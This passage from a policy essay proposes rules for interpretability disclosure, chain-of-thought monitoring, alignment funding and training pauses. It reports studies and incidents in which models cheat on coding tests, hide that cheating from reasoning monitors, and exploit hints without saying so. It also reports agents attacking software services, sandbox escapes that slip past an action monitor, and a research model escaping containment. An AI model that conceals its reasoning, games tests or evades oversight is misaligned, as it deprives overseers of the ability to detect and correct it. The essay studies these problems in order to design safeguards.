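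Companies might respond by studying their models less, since a developer with no findings has nothing embarrassing to publish. The last sentence of the proposed wording would reveal that choice, but a company that doesn't mind admitting it could still avoid the work. The most sensitive details could go to an outside evaluator in confidence, as with test scenarios.

### Publishing negative results

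Anthropic has already published several results that did not come out as hoped. Steering had no effect on misbehaviour in Sonnet 4.5's financial-crimes test. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic struggled to trace changes in behaviour during post-training to particular internal signals, and sometimes had more success with a simple text search of the training data. Researchers elsewhere can use both findings to decide what to work on.

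A legal duty would mainly prevent selective reporting. A company that tests the effect of lowering each of 14 signals in a model can create very different impressions by reporting only the test that raised misbehaviour to 8–9% or only one that had no effect. Outsiders can't see which experiments it left out. Medical researchers address this problem by registering trials before they begin, and a developer could give an outside evaluator a list of its planned tests before running them. Exploratory work would have to be exempt, since researchers often don't know in advance what they will look for, but the report could label it as exploratory.

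A developer that reports "no sign of deception" could be asked to publish how often its tools detect deception that is known to be there. Anthropic found no features for deception or secrecy among those that had grown during Sonnet 4.5's training, but cautioned that this did not rule deception out. To test its tools, a developer could train a known deceptive habit into copies of the model, as in the auditing game, and run the same tools on them. If the tools found the habit in only 3 of 20 copies, a clean result on the real model would be very weak evidence that it isn't deceptive. Planted habits may be easier to find than natural ones, so even a high detection rate could overstate how well the tools work on the real model.

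### Releasing tools or models for outside study

Releasing the interpretability tools themselves would help alignment researchers most, because they could check the developer's interpretation instead of only reading about it. For example, an outsider could test whether a feature labelled "strategic manipulation" also responds to text about chess. Google DeepMind did this for smaller models in 2024, when it released Gemma Scope, a large set of sparse autoencoders for its openly available Gemma models.

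For the most capable models, developers can meet the demand only in part. Publishing the weights would be too risky, and publishing a sparse autoencoder alone would be little use because outsiders would have no activations to apply it to. A developer could instead let approved researchers submit texts and see how strongly chosen features activate, with a limit on the number of queries to make copying the model harder. It could also run steering experiments that outsiders propose. Both options need staff and computing time, so a request for either should specify how many research groups get access and for how long.

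### Requiring that a model be "interpretable"

Nobody can certify today that a model is well understood, because there is no agreed measure of how much of a model people understand. If Amodei's rough figures are right, the features Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet cover at most a few percent of its concepts. Even a complete list of features would not show how they combine to produce an action. A regulator that required certification would have to either reject every frontier model or accept weak evidence of understanding.

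For particular uses, lawmakers may reasonably prefer the strict version. Amodei notes that the law already requires explainable decisions in areas such as mortgage assessment, which prevents lenders from using models whose reasoning they can't explain. A rule like that protects applicants by keeping such models out, which is sensible where an older, simpler method works, but it doesn't help anyone determine whether a general-purpose model is misaligned.

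A legislator who wants more than disclosure could replace a requirement that models be "interpretable" with a test that a developer can fail. The developer would name a behaviour, such as falsely claiming to have run an experiment, and show that its tools detect planted cases of it in copies of the model at a stated false-alarm rate. An outside evaluator would choose some of the planted cases without telling the developer which ones. If the tools missed too many, the developer would need evidence other than the tools' failure to find the behaviour to justify releasing the model.

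## Readable reasoning: asking developers to keep and check chains of thought

Researchers need special tools to interpret a model's activations, but a reasoning model also does part of its work in ordinary text. In July 2025, 41 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, AISI and elsewhere asked developers to keep that text readable. Their paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), describes the opportunity to monitor the text as "fragile" because it may depend on how companies build and train models today. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

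### Why reasoning can reveal what an answer hides

Nearly all frontier models are Transformers, networks that pass information through their layers in one direction for each word they write. A result from a late layer can return to an early one only as text that the model writes and then reads. This limits how many steps in a row the model can take without writing anything down. For a long calculation, it has to use the chain of thought as working memory, as a person uses paper for long division. Models also tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to.

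Training also helps, because reinforcement learning usually scores only the final result, which puts less pressure on a model to tidy up the reasoning that comes before it. Korbak and colleagues note that models caught cheating have written things like "Let's hack" in their reasoning.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI measured how much reading a model's chain of thought helps to catch cheating. A reasoning model that was learning to write software had found ways to pass its tests without doing the work. The researchers asked GPT-4o, a weaker model, to spot the cheating. It caught 60% of cases when it saw only the reasoning model's actions and outputs, and 95% when it could also read the chain of thought.

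### Why the text need not be faithful

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested this by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

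The researchers also trained models in settings where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned a reward. The models learned to exploit the hints on more than 99% of questions, but in most of the settings they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

These results don't contradict the 95% figure. A model can use a hint without needing to reason about it in writing, but cheating on a programming task usually takes some planning. Korbak and colleagues similarly criticize faithfulness tests for mostly using simple questions and not separating what a model must write from what it merely tends to write. Incriminating text is therefore good evidence of a problem, but its absence is only weak evidence that there is none. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main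 clue.

### How training can spoil the evidence

A developer might naturally penalise a model whenever a monitor spots cheating in its reasoning, but this can teach the model to hide its intention to cheat. Baker and colleagues trained an agent with a reward that fell when a monitor found such an intention in its chain of thought. A little of this training made the agent behave better. With more of it, the agent still cheated at a significant rate but stopped revealing the intention in its text, so a developer would have lost that evidence of cheating.

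A developer can cause a milder version of this without meaning to. Korbak and colleagues list several ways, such as rewarding shorter reasoning or showing the reasoning to people who rate the answers. Even training only the final answers to look good may affect the reasoning, because the same weights produce both.

But some training on the text may help. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that training models explicitly for monitorability improved it, even in models whose reasoning had already become less informative. Nobody yet knows whether the gains would survive further training or hold up when a model tries to evade its monitor. Still, the result is a good reason for legislators not to ban every reward that depends on reasoning text. A ban would stop developers from punishing candid text, which is probably harmful, but it would also stop them from rewarding informative text,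 which may be the remedy.

### What became of the recommendations

Korbak and colleagues asked developers to develop standard measures of monitorability, publish the results in system cards, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 was an awkward test of all three requests because the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had co-written the paper.

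OpenAI tested the monitorability of its Astra model and published the results. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card, which reports "a substantial decrease" compared with previous models. The tests measured how much incriminating information the chain of thought contained when the model misbehaved. According to the LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI ran them both under ordinary conditions and with incentives for the model to evade its monitors.

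OpenAI also tested controllability, or how well a model can follow instructions about what its reasoning should contain. Forkast reports 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for Astra, and describes the rise as an improvement. But higher controllability is bad for monitoring, because a model that can shape its reasoning on request could also do so for its own purposes.

The third recommendation had less visible effect. OpenAI released Astra despite the fall. The paper allowed this, since it asked developers only to "consider" monitorability and named no score at which they should hold a model back. The paper also suggested that a developer adopting a design with less readable reasoning should document the decision in the system card. Outsiders instead learned about Astra's design from a leak days before the release, when The Information reported that part of the model used "recurrent depth". In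 this design, information passes through the same layers repeatedly before the model writes anything, which saves computing power but means that some of the reasoning never becomes text.

OpenAI disputed the report's implications. Its researchers said they had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*), and Pachocki promised to share more details of the architecture. The company also told Mills (2026, *AI models are becoming unknowable*) that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that this was unintentional.

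Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry. The 2025 paper's recommendations include no such redline. Several other experts worried less about Astra than about the precedent, since competitors might copy the technique and take it further. The concern about precedent is the better argument for acting now, while most reasoning is still readable and a rule would disrupt little.

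### What the UK institute found

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), a report for AISI based partly on 25 expert interviews, described how oversight of AI was likely to erode without intervention. AISI then tracked the relevant properties in its tests of new models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2 December 2026) reported that many of these properties were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main figures.

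One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing any working. Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for previously tested models was about 6 minutes. This weakens the argument that models have to write out their reasoning. The attack on Hugging Face lasted days and took thousands of steps, so an agent planning something similar would probably still have to write a lot down. But falsifying a test result takes much less thought than a 40-minute problem, and a model might now be able to do it without its written reasoning showing any sign of it.

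AISI also asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but struggled to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words. The models were following explicit instructions, and the study gives no figures on how often they leave content out of their reasoning in real use.

In another experiment, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The rate was 32% for a newer model, which AISI identifies only by the code name DERWENT.

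The 45% excludes runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, which made up 64% of its runs overall. If it refused equally often in this sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of runs. AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. Mythos 5.2 also often considers that it might be in a test, so it may behave differently outside one. The monitor wasn't given the model's reasoning, so the experiment doesn't measure how readable that reasoning was. It does give some idea of how well developers could monitor a model from its actions alone if its reasoning stopped being useful, and action-only monitoring seems to be getting weaker too.

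AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about its own models in November. Its *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that as models get better at predicting text, they also get better at reasoning without writing it down. It also found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can make models better at controlling what they write. Companies do all of this to make models more capable, so the problem will probably grow even if nobody tries to hide anything.

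### Monitoring everything Astra does

In September, OpenAI's Lehane wrote that the company had introduced "universal monitoring of full trajectories, including chains of thought" for Astra. A trajectory is the complete record of the model's reasoning, its actions and their results during a run. OpenAI has also added monitoring for misalignment whenever outside customers use Astra with tools, at "significant compute cost".

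This is an improvement on June, when on-call staff received an alert about agents' odd behaviour but saw no need to stop the test. But a monitor that reads every trajectory can find only what the trajectories contain, and OpenAI's own tests show that Astra's reasoning is less informative. Lehane does not say what share of misbehaviour the system catches, or whether it can block an action before it happens. Without that information, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether reading more text has made up for the loss of detail in it.

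If the law required only monitoring, which Lehane supports, a company could comply by running a monitor on reasoning that had become useless for that purpose. The law should therefore also require companies to measure what the monitor can detect.

### Four duties a legislator could write

The first is for developers to state with each release whether any training reward depended on the chain of thought, directly or through another model that read it, and for what purpose. Indirect pressure is harder to report, since even fixing a flaw that someone noticed by reading the reasoning might shape later models. The law could require a yes or no for direct use and a short description of known indirect effects. An embedded evaluator with access to the training code could check the answer.

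Next, the developer should publish a measure of readability. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes a simple one, in which any capable language model scores a chain of thought for legibility and coverage, roughly whether a reader can follow it and whether it contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer. This would show when reasoning turns into gibberish or skips steps, but clear writing that conceals a motive might still score well. A better measure for alignment would repeat Baker and colleagues' comparison using planted misbehaviour on each new model, and report how much of it a standard monitor catches with and without access to the reasoning. The developer should run the same test on its previous model and give the false-alarm rate for both.

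Europe's regulator may already receive something like this. Constantin (2026) writes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that, under the EU's Code of Practice, developers file the information the 2025 paper asked them to report with the AI Office. Researchers elsewhere would still need a public version.

The third duty is to keep records of the kind that the Hugging Face investigators relied on, because some incidents come to light late. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter and O'Keefe, 2026) mentions that OpenAI's agents attacked the software service RubyGems in May and that independent researchers discovered it only later. A developer should keep the model's complete reasoning from training with tools, testing and internal use for at least a year, and for longer once anyone suspects an incident. Investigators should be able to read it in full, even where a contract limits how much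 they can quote, as OpenAI's agreement with METR does. Customers' conversations raise privacy problems, so for those the duty could cover only sessions that a monitor has flagged.

Finally, developers should give notice before they move to reasoning that people can't read. The trigger could be a test result:

> A frontier developer must notify the regulator if the share of planted misbehaviour caught by a standard monitor that reads a new model's reasoning is at least five percentage points lower than for the developer's previous model. The developer must give notice at least 60 days before its staff begin general use of the new model, and the notice must state the likely cause of the drop and the safeguards that will compensate for it.

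The figure of five points is a guess, and a regulator would need to know how much the score varies between repeated tests before setting one. Requiring only notice would change little, since OpenAI disclosed Astra's decline on the same day it released the model. A model whose score falls that far should stay in restricted research use, as it should after a failed alignment test, until an outside evaluator confirms that the other safeguards catch what the monitor now misses.

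### What this would cost

Readable reasoning is slow and expensive because the model has to produce every word of it. A denser internal format can be faster, as Chivers (2026) explains in *OpenAI's new Astra model has private thoughts*. Recurrent depth makes each request cheaper to compute, at a time when many businesses complain about the price of frontier models. A company that gave up recurrent depth alone could lose customers to one that did not. According to Constantin, Pachocki himself has warned of a race into unmonitorability. If a rule applied to every frontier developer, each would lose less by holding back.

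Companies also have reason to keep raw reasoning secret, because it can show competitors how a model solves problems and help them train an imitation. None of the four duties requires a company to publish it, and Korbak and colleagues deliberately avoided recommending that users see it. If users could see it, companies would come under pressure to train the text to look respectable, which would make it unreliable as evidence. A notice might reveal a new design before release, so the regulator would have to keep the technical details confidential.

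A more fundamental objection is that the law should not lock in a particular architecture. Readable chains of thought are a feature of one generation of models, and a statute protecting them could become outdated or block something safer. Korbak and colleagues share this worry: they think it plausible that training a model's reasoning directly could make it much better aligned, and that firm commitments to preserve the text in its current form could hinder this.

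A ban on recurrent depth would also miss much of the problem. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, said in September that monitoring could get harder for reasons that don't depend on architecture, though that claim suited OpenAI that week. The November study, which he co-wrote, partly supports him, because it found that ordinary improvements in prediction and training also made monitoring harder. But it also found that some architectural changes help models reason without writing, so a regulator has reason to ask about design as well.

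This is why the notice should depend on what a monitor can catch. A developer could then adopt any design, provided that something else, perhaps a probe or tighter limits on the model's permissions, caught as much misbehaviour as reading the text used to. O'Keefe and Winter are stricter, arguing that advances in capability "cannot come at the expense of AI scrutability". They may be right about the most dangerous uses, since lie detectors and other internal tools still do badly on unfamiliar cases and might not adequately replace readable reasoning. But if applied to every model, their rule would forbid a small loss of readability even where better safeguards more than made up for it.

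## Money and computing power for alignment research: the UK's Alignment Project and OpenAI's 20% pledge

Research into better monitors, tests and interpretability tools costs money, mainly for researchers' pay and compute, the computing power needed to train and run models. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it then had to alignment research. In July 2025, the UK's AISI set up the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment researchers around the world. The fund is tiny compared with a frontier developer's budget, but outsiders can see much more of how its money was used.

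### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team to work out how to align AI systems much smarter than people, which the company hoped to do within four years. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead the team. OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over those four years.

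"To date" ties the amount to what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the promise would not grow with the company. The pledge also leaves open how the compute would be divided between the four years. One of the people who spoke to Kahn (2024) for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* said the team never found out. It could have meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

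Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing capacity when it made the promise, and its capacity then tripled every year. Its spending on compute has grown at roughly that rate, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, published by the research group Epoch AI. The table shows the share of OpenAI's total capacity that alignment would have received under each reading of the promise.

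| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| 5 units every year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 1 unit for three years, then 17 | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

Someone who remembered only "20%" would have expected that figure in every column. OpenAI could have defended any of the three rows.

The pledge had another loophole. OpenAI dedicated the compute to the problem rather than to the team, and wrote that it expected many teams to contribute, so it could have counted work done elsewhere in the company. Outsiders could not have checked this without a published account of how much compute each team used.

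### What the team received

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it. About half a dozen people familiar with its work told Kahn that the team had never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more in between. These people said the company's leaders routinely turned down the team's requests.

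The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. But Leike, who had just resigned, had already complained publicly that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute". He gave no figures, so his posts support the claim that the team lacked compute, but not the reported size of the shortage.

The team had about 25 people when it closed. It had published experiments on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said a lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas. The pledge may have depended in practice on one executive's influence. Several sources thought Sutskever was the only member of the team with enough standing in the company to win an argument over chips, and he had stopped taking part after the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023.

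### What OpenAI commits to now

OpenAI no longer promises a fixed share of its computing power to alignment research. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published a month after the Hugging Face breach, the company says it is "continuing to invest aggressively in alignment research" but doesn't give an amount.

The same post does contain a 20% figure, which is easy to confuse with the 2023 pledge. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors (inference means running a model, as opposed to adjusting its weights). If the monitored work took up a quarter of the company's compute, the monitoring would add only 5% of the total. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI will not bill customers for it. The monitoring is worth having, but its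 compute mostly goes to watching today's models, whereas the 2023 pledge was meant for research on how to align future ones.

OpenAI's non-profit parent made a far larger promise in October 2025, an initial $25 billion for health and "AI resilience". AI resilience covers technical safety, but also cyber security and the economic effects of AI. Under the announcement, alignment could get billions of dollars or almost nothing.

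### The Alignment Project

AISI launched its fund with over £15 million. The first partners included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the charity Schmidt Sciences, two British public research funders, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. Tech.eu's *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) lists grants of up to £1 million per project and £5 million in Amazon cloud computing credits. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, called alignment one of the most "under-resourced challenges of our time".

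More than 800 applications arrived from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 of them based on relevance, feasibility, innovation, team capability and how far others could act on the results. Its staff then helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board judged the full proposals. In February 2026, UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the winners. By then, new partners including OpenAI and Microsoft had raised the total funding to £27 million, or about £450,000 per project if all of it went to these 60.

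The grants funded work in fields beyond computer science. Economists at Yale and MIT are using the theory of incentives to design rules for deployed AI systems. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training algorithm whose results follow a known probability distribution, which might make it easier to predict what kind of model a training run will produce. LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two parts communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the exchange.

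Bengio also sat on the project's advisory board when it launched, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. So did Zico Kolter, a member of the board of OpenAI, which later provided about a fifth of the money. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that its grant does not influence the selection of grantees. Bengio was an adviser, but AISI's reviewers may well have judged LawZero's proposal without him. In a field this small, many of the best-qualified advisers will have ties to applicants. AISI could show how it handled these ties by publishing who stepped aside from which decisions.

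The fund has less to show on results and continuity. Its website listed no findings in August 2026, which is not surprising six months after the awards. The next round is a bigger disappointment. In February, AISI said applications would open in the summer. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the fund's own page, later said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though the institute expected to run other academic grants. A researcher who planned to hire someone because of the February announcement would have been left waiting.

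### How much goes to safety?

In October 2023, Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and more than 20 other researchers called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They wanted this spending to be comparable to spending on capabilities.

Anthropic has published the closest thing to a current figure for a frontier developer. It estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes (*Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). This is well below a third, but compute is only part of a research budget. Safety teams may spend relatively more on people, so safety's share of the budget could be higher. The estimate also covers only one week, so it can't show a trend.

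The definition of "safety" can change the result more than any of this. Imagine a company with 100 units of compute. It uses 60 for research and development and 40 to serve customers. As at Anthropic, 6% of the research compute, or 3.6 units, goes to safety research, half of it on alignment and half on misuse by people. Monitoring 20 units of research inference at OpenAI's rate of 20% takes another 4 units. Training the company's product to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests takes 6 units. I made up all of these numbers except the 6% and the 20%.

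| What the company counts as safety | Units | Share of research compute | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research only | 1.8 | 3% | 1.8% |
| All safety research | 3.6 | 6% | 3.6% |
| Safety research and monitoring | 7.6 | 12.7% | 7.6% |
| All of these and product training | 13.6 | 22.7% | 13.6% |

The same company could truthfully report 1.8% or 22.7%. If it also counted work on bias and privacy, which the term "ethical use" would allow, it might reach one third without doing any more alignment research.

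Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Josh You. If half of that went to research and the week in July was typical, safety work used, by a rough estimate, about $300 million in three months. The whole Alignment Project is worth about $36 million, which Anthropic spends at that rate in roughly eight hours. Other funders outside the companies are narrowing the gap slightly. FAR.AI, a safety research non-profit, secured over $30 million in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Resolution, a newer research organisation, has a $160 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving.

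Estimates of staff numbers are rougher. Stephen McAleese, who counts the field's organisations and their employees, estimated that there were about 600 full-time technical AI safety researchers in 2025, twice the estimate for 2022. AISI alone has more than 100 technical staff, though not all of them work on alignment.

### Is money what the field lacks?

A sceptic could say that good alignment researchers are scarce, so extra money will only raise their salaries or pay for weaker work. Coefficient Giving seems to take this concern seriously. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $52 million of the grant depends on a combination of successful hiring and the need for compute.

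The Alignment Project offers some evidence on the other side. It funded fewer than one in thirteen applicants. Many of the rejected proposals may have been poor, but OpenAI wrote that its contribution increased the number of "already-vetted, high-quality projects" that the fund could support, so at least some good proposals had lacked funding. OpenAI's superalignment team is an even clearer case, because it had the researchers but lacked the chips.

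Attracting talent also depends partly on pay. Resolution offers much higher pay than universities and non-profits usually do, although it won't match the shares that frontier companies give their staff. Compute can also increasingly replace some labour. Resolution plans to spend part of its grant on AI systems to do some of the reasoning in its theoretical research, so the same number of people could use much more money than a few years ago.

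### Research that also sells

Some alignment research makes products better. Alignment researchers developed reinforcement learning from people's judgements as a way to teach a model goals that are hard to write down, and the technique later helped to turn text predictors into ChatGPT. A company could meet a spending target with work like this, which it would have paid for anyway. (Safety benchmarks that mostly measure ability create a similar problem.)

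Public funding doesn't fully avoid this. The Stanford project will also examine whether a change to the model's design can speed up training and improve performance. That isn't a reason to reject the project, because a more predictable training method might also be valuable for alignment. So a legislator can't simply exclude research with commercial uses from what counts as alignment research.

Outside money is better spent on work that companies have little reason to do. OpenAI concedes that companies have no particular advantage in many kinds of useful research, such as theoretical work that might matter if today's methods stop working. Companies also have little reason to replicate studies, publish negative results, or run studies that might make their products look bad.

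### Chips without models

Frontier developers have an advantage in experiments that need their own models. An academic with a large grant may still be unable to study the internals of the model that caused an incident, so researcher access to models is a separate demand from funding.

Researchers can still do much with less. The replication of Anthropic's auditing game used an openly available model. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on models whose weights are public. The Alignment Project can provide credits for cloud computing and for querying companies' models, though queries give only black-box access.

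Governments can also build their own computers. The UK's Isambard-AI, in Bristol, has about 5,400 advanced chips, enough to retrain open models and study their internals but far too few to train a frontier model. In the United States, the National Science Foundation has run a pilot since 2024 that gives researchers computing time from public agencies and companies.

California's SB 53 provides for something similar, called CalCompute. A consortium would design a public computing cluster, preferably at the University of California, and send the legislature a plan by 1 January 2027. This part of the law takes effect only when the legislature sets aside money for it. The law lists safe AI among the cluster's purposes but doesn't reserve any of it for safety research, so a funded CalCompute could fill up with other worthy projects. Californians could ask for the money and for a reserved share,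 such as 20% of the cluster's chip-hours each year, with a public list of the projects that used them. (A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour.)

### Wording a funding demand

OpenAI's promise had a percentage but an unclear denominator, no definition of what counted and no published account. A demand on developers needs all four:

> Every six months, a frontier developer must publish how it divided its research compute among three uses: alignment research, monitoring and other safeguards, and everything else. Research compute means all compute not used to serve customers. Alignment research means work whose main purpose is to find out whether models behave as intended, or to make them do so. The developer must devote at least 10% of its research compute to alignment research. An outside auditor must check a sample of the records.

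The 10% minimum is a guess, above Anthropic's 6% for all safety work and far below a third. Companies may reasonably object to any fixed number, since the right amount depends on what researchers could do with it. A legislator who agrees could drop the minimum and keep the disclosure requirement, which would at least let people compare companies.

Anthropic has already proposed publishing this kind of information. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three things developers could report, and the company plans to let embedded evaluators monitor the figures.

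Checking them would take some work. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest that companies log every workload with its chip-hours, type of chip, user and purpose. Without the type of chip, a company could give its alignment researchers the oldest hardware and count each hour in full. Dean and Larsen think thorough auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if a company tried hard to cheat. If that means six percentage points, an auditor could easily confirm their example of a cut in capabilities research from 66% of compute to 20%, but could not tell whether alignment research got 10% or 5%. It would be more practical to check the alignment projects one by one, which is feasible because there are fewer of them.

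Companies should also report how much compute their alignment researchers requested but did not get. This number would have revealed the superalignment team's shortage within a few months, and it doesn't depend on anyone's view of what share of compute alignment should get. Researchers might inflate their requests, so an auditor would also need to read some of them.

Non-experts could also specify where the extra compute should come from. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares two sources in an economic model. Taking compute from customers reduces the services they get without changing when new capabilities arrive, while taking it from capabilities research delays those capabilities and gives safety research more time. In the main version of the model, taking compute from customers early on lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, within one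 percentage point of the best policy tested that also cut capabilities research. These figures depend on assumptions about how much risk a unit of safety research removes, which nobody has measured. A more useful result for legislators is that committing a fixed share of compute before anyone knows how well safety research works does little harm in the model, unless the research also advances capabilities. So defining safety research to exclude ordinary product work matters at least as much as the exact share.

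The Alignment Project already publishes its total funding, its grantees and how it chose them. British voters could ask it to also publish a budget for each of the next three years, an opening date for each funding round, and a short report from every project when its grant ends, including the projects that failed.

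## Slowing development: the company pauses of 2026

Alignment research takes time as well as money, and some campaigners want developers to allow more time for it by slowing or stopping AI development. Two leading American companies briefly did so in 2026. Sam Altman said that the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI paused frontier training again in August (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026) and for a third time from 20 September to 1 October. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had put off training its next model.

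### What stopped and what continued

OpenAI paused training in September after an internal research model escaped a restricted training environment through a gap in the filter on its internet look-ups, and a kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*.

Anthropic had no such incident. According to Amodei's essay, as quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company decided that the next generation of models needed a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time.

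| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 20 September to 1 October | November to January, or later |
| What stopped | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Pretraining of its next model |
| What continued | Sales of released models, such as GPT-6 Astra | Smaller-scale research and use of existing models |
| Stated reason | A research model had gained limited internet access | To meet a higher standard before training began |
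| Safety work | Tighter containment and a faster way to halt a model | Better protection of the weights and better alignment |

OpenAI's pause has produced more so far. By November, its frontier training ran without live internet access, and its strongest models were continually testing the containment. OpenAI also says that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. These improvements limit what a misaligned model can reach, but they don't make it better aligned.

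Anthropic's plan includes more alignment work. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that dozens of engineers and researchers had already switched from building more capable models to safety and security work, and that over 100 more, including some senior leaders, are now doing the same. These newer transfers come from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. If 100 people spent the whole six weeks on safety, they would do about twelve person-years of work, though some will need part of that time to learn the field.

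Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. After training any model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using it in research on making future models more capable.

### Why six weeks becomes two or three days

The AI Futures Project's median estimate was that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher, but far below six weeks.

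The group's model forecasts when developers will have enough "effective compute" for AI to take over the work of programmers and then of researchers. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. The model also includes feedback, because AI that speeds up coding helps produce the next improvement. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, cite METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They expect AI to be able to replace a company's human researchers sometime in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development.

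Lifland assumes that Anthropic's research and development continues during the training delay. This accounts for most of the difference between delaying training by weeks and delaying progress by days. Researchers keep finding better algorithms in November and December, and the January run can use them. Anthropic loses only the help that the new model would have given its researchers during those six weeks. If the new model would make research 5% faster than the current one does, having it 42 days late would set research back by 5% of 42 days, or about two days. The 5% is invented, but the example shows how a long delay to one training run can slow overall progress only slightly.

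By the same reasoning, stopping all research for six weeks would cost Anthropic nearly the full six weeks.

The 14-day wait has a larger modeled effect because it applies to every new frontier model. Later models should speed up research far more than today's do, so waiting two weeks for one will slow research more. If Anthropic kept to the wait throughout the period of rapid progress, Lifland expects it to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants a law that imposes a wait of 60 to 90 days on every company. Lifland estimates that this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

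Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same group's model and got similar results. A 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days. The delays are this short because researchers keep working with the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

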